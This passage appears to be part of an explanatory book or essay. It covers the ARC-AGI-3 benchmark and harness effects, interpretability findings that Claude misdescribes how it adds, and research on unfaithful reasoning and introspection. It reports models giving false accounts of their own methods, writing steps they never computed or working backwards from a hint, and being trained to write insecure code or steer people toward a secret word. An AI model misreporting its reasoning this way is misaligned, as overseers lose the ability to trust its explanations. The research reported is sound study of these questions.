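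The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the examiners divide a typical successful person's number of actions by the AI's number and square the result. Suppose the person takes 10 actions on every level of a five-level game. An AI matches this on the first three levels, takes 20 actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It gets full credit for three levels and (10/20)², or 25 per cent, for the fourth. The levels have weights from 1 to 5, so its score for the game is

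(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47 per cent.

Official runs stop when the AI has used five times the human number of actions, so the slowest possible success earns 4 per cent.

The number of actions is a practical stand-in for E in the formula, since each action gives the player a little more experience of the game. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. The score also does not subtract P, the knowledge the player already had. The designers rely on making the games new enough to keep P small.

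ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve all the games applies to a group of people rather than to each individual. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 had a similar rule that at least two people had to solve each task, out of at most ten who tried it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

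AI models at first scored almost nothing. When the test was released in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with Opus 4.6 at 0.25 per cent. The April edition of the technical report puts Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 per cent. Between the two reports, ARC Prize had changed the human baseline from the second-best of ten players to one nearer the middle, which is easier to match. GPT-5.5 scored no higher, at 0.43 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. All these scores are from the semi-private games, which developers can't see and which are harder than the public ones.

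### One model, two scores

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort.

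| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW itself had repeated, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard test, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that test.

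Oddly, a little reasoning halves the score in the middle column. A likely explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low reasoning effort, some of that work moves into the hidden reasoning, which disappears after every move.

The 99.9 per cent may be due to the model or to the software, which can certainly carry the ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Human Intelligence Harness, into which the Foundation put as much human knowledge of the public games as it could. It scores 95.3 per cent on them, and is an almost pure case of P. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another.

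Chollet rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The adapter is legitimate by this rule, since it keeps the model's own reasoning and adds nothing about the games.

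OpenAI turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed history, for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. If the features supplied the ability to learn games, Sol should have come much closer to Astra, especially as the public games are easier. So most of Astra's 99.9 per cent must come from the model itself rather than the features.

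Both scores therefore measure trained ability, under different conditions, and the trained model's ceiling is at least as high as the higher score. The adapter allows a fairer comparison between Astra and people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a move ago. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can tell what is worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do this, and uses the harness because it treats every company's models alike. Astra is evidently much worse at taking notes for itself than at working out games. Someone who looked only at the 62.7 per cent score would probably have mistaken this weakness for slow learning.

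### Learning with fixed weights

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra learns each game without any change to its weights. Its knowledge of the game is in its notes and in the reasoning that the adapter preserves. In one game, its notes included "rotate=(49,18)", a record of where to click to make something turn. This is in-context learning again, on a larger scale than a few examples in a prompt.

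A very small program can also learn from an example without changing internally, and if training had produced such a program, it would have produced a learner. Suppose a program takes three numbers, divides the second by the first and multiplies the result by the third. Given 2, 6 and 7, it outputs 21. Given 2, 8 and 7, it outputs 28. It has picked up the new multiple from a single example, whereas the one-weight network had to change its weight over several presentations.

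Chollet classes a finished network as a skill program, not an intelligent system. But he considers an engine an intelligent system if it looks at an ARC task and produces a program to solve it. A trained language model can be both, because it learns when someone gives it a new task. So his objection to calling a finished network intelligent applies to one that only triples numbers, but not automatically to one that can learn in context.

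Examples in a prompt don't always cause learning. An example such as "2 → 6" may only indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. To show that the model has learned something from the examples, a tester needs a rule that it couldn't have learned already, so the ARC tasks can show learning only if they are really new to the model.

### Changing the weights during the test

Some systems change their weights during a test, a method called test-time training. Suppose an ARC task has three example pairs. The system hides the output of one pair and practises predicting it from the other two, then repeats this for each of the other pairs. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. The system takes some gradient steps on these exercises, answers the real question and typically goes back to its old weights for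 the next task.

The technical report calls this method the breakthrough of the 2024 competition. It reached 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only 4 billion weights.

Here the learner is the weights together with the training procedure, as the second engineer said of the one-weight network. But the starting weights also affect the score. The NVIDIA team first trained its model on large numbers of artificial puzzles, so its 24 per cent reflects learning both before and during the test. Chollet's formula penalises the earlier learning, while the competition score doesn't.

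### Can training improve learning itself?

Earlier training gave the one-weight network a head start on some new tasks but didn't make it learn faster. Training that also adjusts the learning rate can make the network learn faster.

Suppose an outer training procedure gives the network a series of tasks, each to output a different multiple of the input 2, and keeps the learning rate that reduces the error fastest. It will settle on 0.125, because at that rate the network can learn any multiple from one presentation.

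This is a gain in learning efficiency, and it would raise the system's intelligence under Chollet's formula. The learning rate contains no information about which multiple comes next, so P stays the same while E falls. Training can therefore make a system more intelligent by his definition, but not for a task the system has already mastered.

If the teacher uses the input 3 instead of 2, the slope of the error is steeper. At a rate of 0.125, every update then overshoots and leaves the weight 25 per cent further from its target than before, so the network never learns. At the old rate of 0.05, it would have needed only two presentations to bring the error below 0.01. Training raised the rate to one that suits an input of 2, which made the network better at learning tasks with that input but unable to learn tasks with an input of 3.

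Language models show the same result less clearly. According to the technical report, base models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, while the best reasoning models, which developers make by training base models further, do very well. So something in the further training, together with the time to reason that it teaches a model to use, turns a model that learns poorly from examples into one that learns well. Whether the training creates this ability or elicits it, the trained system learns more from three example pairs of grids.

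### A better learner or a better-prepared one?

The opposite explanation is that recent models have seen so many similar puzzles that little remains for them to learn. Chollet designed ARC so that nobody could easily produce more tasks like it, but he and his co-authors accept in the technical report that this defence no longer holds. A developer can ask a model to invent new tasks and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that worked and repeat the process millions of times. They believe that something like this has happened with both earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. As evidence they cite Gemini 3, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

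That evidence shows that Gemini was familiar with the format, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity. People who have seen ARC puzzles before also know what to expect, but they still have to find the rule in each new puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for, because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones. But developers have known the format since its release, and a private test called Witness gives some reason to suspect that they have trained for it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Guanghan Ning,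 who built Witness, says that this pattern fits training on games of this genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

Knowledge can greatly raise a score on first contact. Agno, a software company, reports that the small model Gemini Flash scored 37 on the public games without help and 96 when given notes that GPT-5.6 had made while playing. Agno was testing its own product, and nobody seems to have checked the result. But if it is roughly right, a model whose weights, and therefore capacity to learn, have not changed can look like a far more efficient learner because it has another model's notes on what to expect.

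The best evidence on the other side is how few actions Astra needs. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games it solved. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, wrote that Astra was a step change in "how efficiently it learns". ARC Prize and OpenAI describe no result for Astra on a test like Witness, which would show whether it is as efficient when the genre changes.

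Part of the disagreement is about what to count as knowledge. Chollet holds that knowledge about the world should count against a system but strategies for learning should not, because they are its intelligence. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge also makes learning easier. His formula offers a better way to draw it. Suppose training has taught a model to press each key once in a new game and write down what moved, and also that coloured blocks usually open doors of the same colour. The key-pressing strategy adds nothing to P because it doesn't shorten the description of any particular game's solution, whereas the knowledge about blocks does shorten it in games where it is true. A model that has trained on thousands of games has probably acquired both strategies that make it a better learner and knowledge that makes it better prepared.

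Chollet's position has changed somewhat. In 2019 he thought that neural networks of the time resembled the program that copies the nearest stored case. In April, five months before Astra, the 2026 report said that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence". It still maintained that they can automate a field only if their training covered it well and something can check their answers. It also said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation remained well out of reach. In September ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

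OpenAI's complaint about the harness is the most concrete criticism of the test, and Chollet has largely accepted it. The report's explanation of the gap between models and people is easier to dispute. It claims that knowledge of a field doesn't limit human reasoning in the way that it limits a model's, but Chollet's 2019 paper gives good examples of such limits in people. Most people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, but struggle in three and can't manage four. He concluded that human intelligence is itself specialised for the kinds of problem that our ancestors faced. If so, a model can be intelligent even if it learns quickly only in areas that resemble its training. Its intelligence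 depends on how wide those areas are compared with ours, which a set of games in a single format can't measure.

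## A language model that adds correctly and misdescribes how

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's account of how it did a sum with its internal workings. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the smallest model Anthropic offered, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but they found that it had used a different method internally.

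### Two routes to 95

The model works on the sum along two routes at the same time and combines the results.

| Route | What it uses | What it looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One number near 36, one near 60 | Roughly what such numbers add up to | Near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ending in 6, one ending in 9 | The last digit of 6 + 9 | Ends in 5 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to fall between 90 and 100 to lead to 95. In the school method, 3 + 5 makes 8, and the carried 1 turns 80 into 90. Here the rough estimate already puts the sum in the 90s, so nothing needs to be carried. The model's account was therefore partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9 into something ending in 5, but it doesn't seem to have carried the 1.

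A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable. The researchers traced which features raised the probability of 95, discarded the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. To see what each arithmetic feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" should be active for exactly 200 of them.

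All this describes the substitute, so the researchers also intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9, and its rough estimate stayed mostly intact. That is fairly good evidence against carrying, because the school method needs the ones digits to work out the tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, when by the same logic it should have answered 92, so their account is close to what the model does but not exact.

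The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases it captures a small fraction of the computation, so the model could be doing some carrying in the part they couldn't interpret. They did check whether the model adds differently in a conversation than in a bare sum. When they traced how it produced the 95 that it went on to explain, they found the same features as in the bare sum.

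Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotating it, much like the small network that learned to add on a clock face. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the answer leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. These remainders fit 4 as well as 14, so the model also needs something that tracks larger differences, as Claude's rough route does.

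### Why training leaves the gap

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. When a base model trains on text in which 95 follows "36 + 59 =", training equally rewards any internal method that predicts 95. The training text also includes explanations of addition, most of them written by people who learned to carry at school. A model that predicts those explanations well will describe carrying, whatever method it uses to add.

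Imitation may even discourage a true account. Suppose that the training text explains a sum by carrying. If a model gives this explanation a probability of 90 per cent, its code length, the measure Donoway and colleagues use, is 0.15 bits. For a more truthful model that gives most of its probability to an account of two parallel routes, and only 10 per cent to carrying, the code length is 3.3 bits. Training reduces the code length of the training text, so it would push the truthful model towards the false explanation.

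Rewarding right answers doesn't correct this, because a program that checks only the 95 gives the same reward whatever the explanation. Rewarding true explanations would require someone to know the internal method, and Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human work to understand the circuits behind even a short prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies this remedy by testing whether models can learn to describe their own internal mechanisms, and whether they can do so better than another model that has learned to explain them from outside.

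The explanation is also a separate piece of computation. By the time the model starts to explain itself, the addition problem and its answer are both in the text, and it can construct a plausible explanation from those alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this later computation uses whatever produced the answer. The paper also warns that when an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, the explaining computation may still have used that influence, and no amount of reading transcripts will show whether it did. The arithmetic example is less ambiguous, because the model described a step that it apparently never took.

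Anthropic offers its explanation of the gap only as a possibility. Training copies of one model on the same sums with different written explanations would test it directly. If the copies described their methods differently but still added by the same two routes, there would be a much stronger case that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition separately.

### When the reasoning comes before the answer

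Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This ought to make their descriptions of how they reached the answer more accurate, since the answer can then depend on the written steps. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched steps in its internal computation. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that would lead there.

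Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked what reinforcement learning does to this dependence. Their main measure cuts the written reasoning short at every possible point, makes the model answer immediately, and compares its confidence in the original answer with its confidence after the full reasoning:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

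T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the reasoning is ten tokens long and the model ends up giving its answer a probability of 95 per cent. If that probability is only 5 per cent until the ninth token, each of the first eight cuts contributes about 0.71 (with logarithms to base 2), and the score is 0.57. If it is already 94 per cent after one token and stays there until the last, the score is below 0.001. The reasoning in the second case might be flawless, but the model had settled on its answer after the first token.

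The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also measured whether a stronger model could recover the answer from the reasoning without the question, and its ability to do so fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

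A model can keep writing reasoning that it doesn't need because the reward gives it no incentive to stop. Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. On the puzzles where the written reasoning had ended up both unimportant and uninformative, this copy did about 5 points better on average than the one that reasoned. On the others, it did 18 points worse. This fits the theory of what transformers can do in a single pass, since a model that can't solve a puzzle without writing things down has to use what it writes.

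They also found two remedies. The first, tested on eight puzzles where causal importance was close to zero, was to have the model imitate 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before the same reinforcement learning. Causal importance then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. The second was to add the causal-importance score to the reward, which raised the score without reducing accuracy. So training by results doesn't inevitably produce the gap.

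These were small models, the largest with 7 billion weights, and many of the puzzles came from outside mathematics, so the count of 19 out of 40 is weak evidence about the best current systems. The measure also detects only whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether they truthfully describe how they affect it. A model could use its written steps as scratch paper for a calculation that the steps don't mention.

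### People misdescribe themselves too

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that followed a set of rules, without telling them that there were any rules. In a simpler set than his, every string might start with T, continue with any number of Ps, then have an X, and end in either S or VS. TXS and TPPXVS would be allowed, but TXPS wouldn't. Reber then told people that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into allowed and forbidden ones. They were right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though they could say little about the rules. He called this implicit learning.

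His critics thought that people who couldn't state the grammar had learned something simpler, and could report more of it than he supposed. In the small example, no allowed string contains the pair XP, so anyone who has noticed which pairs are common can reject TXPS without knowing the rules. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied the strings. Don Dulany and colleagues had earlier asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks accounted for most of their success in judging the strings.

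Despite this criticism, some of the learning seems not to need conscious memory of the examples. Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire reported in 1992 that patients with amnesia sorted strings about as well as healthy people, even though they were worse at recognising which strings they had seen. Claude's case is different because it confidently gave a wrong explanation, while Reber's participants mostly had none.

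Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected human cases of that kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by to pick the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation work out a sensible reason for the choice without looking inward, and that an onlooker asked to guess would give much the same reason. Anthropic thinks Claude does something very similar.

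The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may never have been anyone's reason for choosing a pair. If people examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, they were comparing quality, as they said, and position affected only the order of comparison. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant had seen only one arrangement, so she could not know what she would have chosen in a different one. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked and when. People report quite accurately what they are thinking while they work on a problem, but much less accurately why they did something earlier.

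### What models do get right about themselves

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with onlookers gives a good test of self-knowledge. If a model knows about itself only what anyone could infer, another model with the same information should predict its behaviour equally well. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same data, and that when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. The paper takes this as evidence of privileged access, though the models predicted their output, not the process behind it.

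*Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) found that models can describe habits they were never told they had. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that paper's set-ups in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer gambles to safe rewards, another to write insecure code, and two more to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word. None of the training examples described the habit. They then asked the models about themselves, for example whether they preferred risk or safety.

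| Habit | Answers that correctly described it |
|---|---|
| Choosing gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56% |

These are high rates, but the mechanism may be shallow. Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. The pattern may simply push the model towards everything to do with risk, so that it picks the gamble and also picks the word "risk" when asked what it likes. The self-description would then be true without the model having detected anything about itself. A general tendency to confess can't explain the effect, however, because the pattern for insecure code produced the right answer about gambling only about a tenth of the time.

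In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to rule out such shortcuts. By his standard, a report must be accurate, depend on the internal state it describes, and not come from the model reading its own earlier words. The model must also register the state in some way before naming it. If a researcher stimulates the units for "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, the stimulation may lead it to complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" before it has registered anything.

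Lindsey created a state whose content he knew by recording a model's internal activity when asked about a word such as "dust" and subtracting its average activity for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. The model succeeded only if it said yes before mentioning the word. An impulse to talk about dust would not by itself produce that yes.

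Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 random words at the best layer and injection strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3 per cent unlikely. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. None of the base models he tested did better than chance at the task, so further training either created the ability or brought it out.

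In another experiment he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also planted the idea of bread in the model's activity from before the reply, it answered that it had meant to say the word. Later text can therefore draw on earlier internal states, so the network's design doesn't rule out a true account of the arithmetic. But the model's second answer was false, because he had inserted the word himself.

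*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, tells the model that half the trials are controls and grades noticing an injection separately from naming it. The separation matters because noticing and naming may be different abilities. Neither is much like describing a method. A model that can report "dust" one time in five has noticed one planted idea, but to explain its arithmetic it would have to report two calculations, what each contributed, and how it combined them.

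### Knowing how without knowing why

Philosophers argued about skill without self-knowledge long before language models. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people can do something intelligently without first consulting a rule. Consulting a rule is itself something that one can do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting another rule, and so on, nobody could ever begin. At some point a person must just know how to do something, even in school arithmetic. Someone who really does carry the 1 can explain that step, but if asked how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15, she can only say that she remembers it.

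Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride, and she can know this in a practical form without being able to put it into words. If they are right, Claude might have factual knowledge of its method of adding in the same practical form. The dispute is less relevant here than it looks, because both sides accept that a skilled person may be unable to describe her skill.

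Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called such knowledge tacit and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering in the direction she is falling, and the faster she is going, the gentler the curve has to be. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't enable anyone to ride. Polanyi's point was that a skill can be hard to turn into instructions. Claude's arithmetic isn't tacit in quite that sense, since two short sentences describe its routes well enough for anyone to try them, but Claude couldn't describe them itself.

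Daniel Dennett went further than either, arguing that evolution and computers show "competence without comprehension", and that we wrongly assume comprehension must come first. Termites build elaborate, well-ventilated mounds without understanding architecture, and the beads in MENACE produced sound moves though they had no idea of the game. Dennett thought comprehension was real but came in degrees and consisted of further competences, such as being able to explain, adapt and criticise what one does. John Searle denied that competences could add up to understanding. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, and understands none of it however good his answers become.

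### Does intelligence require reasons?

The best argument that it does is that a learner with a false picture of its own method can't reliably find its own faults, and will mislead anyone who tries to help. Suppose Claude had answered 85. A teacher who trusted its account would conclude that it had forgotten to carry the 1, and would set it exercises in carrying. But by the method it seems to use, an answer of 85 would mean that its rough estimate had come out below 90, and practice in carrying might not improve that estimate.

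Ryle would have accepted part of this. He didn't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a trained seal for performing flawlessly. On his account, an intelligent performer notices and corrects her mistakes and adjusts what she does next based on what she has just done, but she doesn't have to be able to explain how she does it.

Skilled people often can't say how, or say it wrongly. Suppose a ball spends four seconds in the air and travels towards a fielder at 10 metres per second. If he is standing where it will land, and we ignore air resistance and his own height, he has to look up at these angles:

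| Time | Height of the ball | Angle of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14.7 m | 26° |
| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 44° |
| 3 seconds | 14.7 m | 56° |
| Just before 4 seconds | Almost 0 | 63° |

The ball falls for the last two seconds, but the fielder's gaze keeps rising until he catches it. Fielders run so that their gaze keeps rising, which brings them to the right place. In 2010, Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes asked people who could catch how their gaze moved, and many believed that it went up and then down. They had described the ball's path, which everyone knows, instead of their own gaze. It would be strange to think them worse at catching because of this error, which is the same sort as Claude's.

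Claude applies addition well beyond plain sums, without a correct account of how it adds. This is a counterexample to the usual claim that someone without reasons can repeat a skill but can't apply it anywhere new. One might use that claim to argue that reasons count for more in thought, and so in intelligence, than in a bodily skill like catching. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. One reference cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, and the model predicted that year using several of the same features as in the plain sum. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, it predicted 1998. In another case the model used 4 + 5 as a step towards (4 + 5) × 3, and answered 27 without outputting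 the 9.

"Knowing one's reasons" can mean knowing what caused one's answer or knowing why the answer is right, and the dispute is easier to settle if we separate the two. Claude's explanation about carrying is a false account of what caused it to answer 95, but it is a valid proof that 36 and 59 make 95. MENACE had neither kind of knowledge. The fielders were wrong about what guided their running and probably didn't know why their way of running works.

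Knowing why an answer is right is much more plausibly part of intelligence than knowing what caused one to give it, as a change of rules shows. In a system that counts in twelves, 36 means three twelves and six, and 59 means five twelves and nine. The memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5 is now useless. Someone who understands carrying will see that 6 and 9 make one twelve and three, carry the 1, and get 93. A language model could do the same by writing out the school method, which it wrongly claimed to have used for 36 + 59. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in the ordinary system but made many more mistakes in others. Only using a justification on an unfamiliar problem shows whether a learner can do more than recite it.
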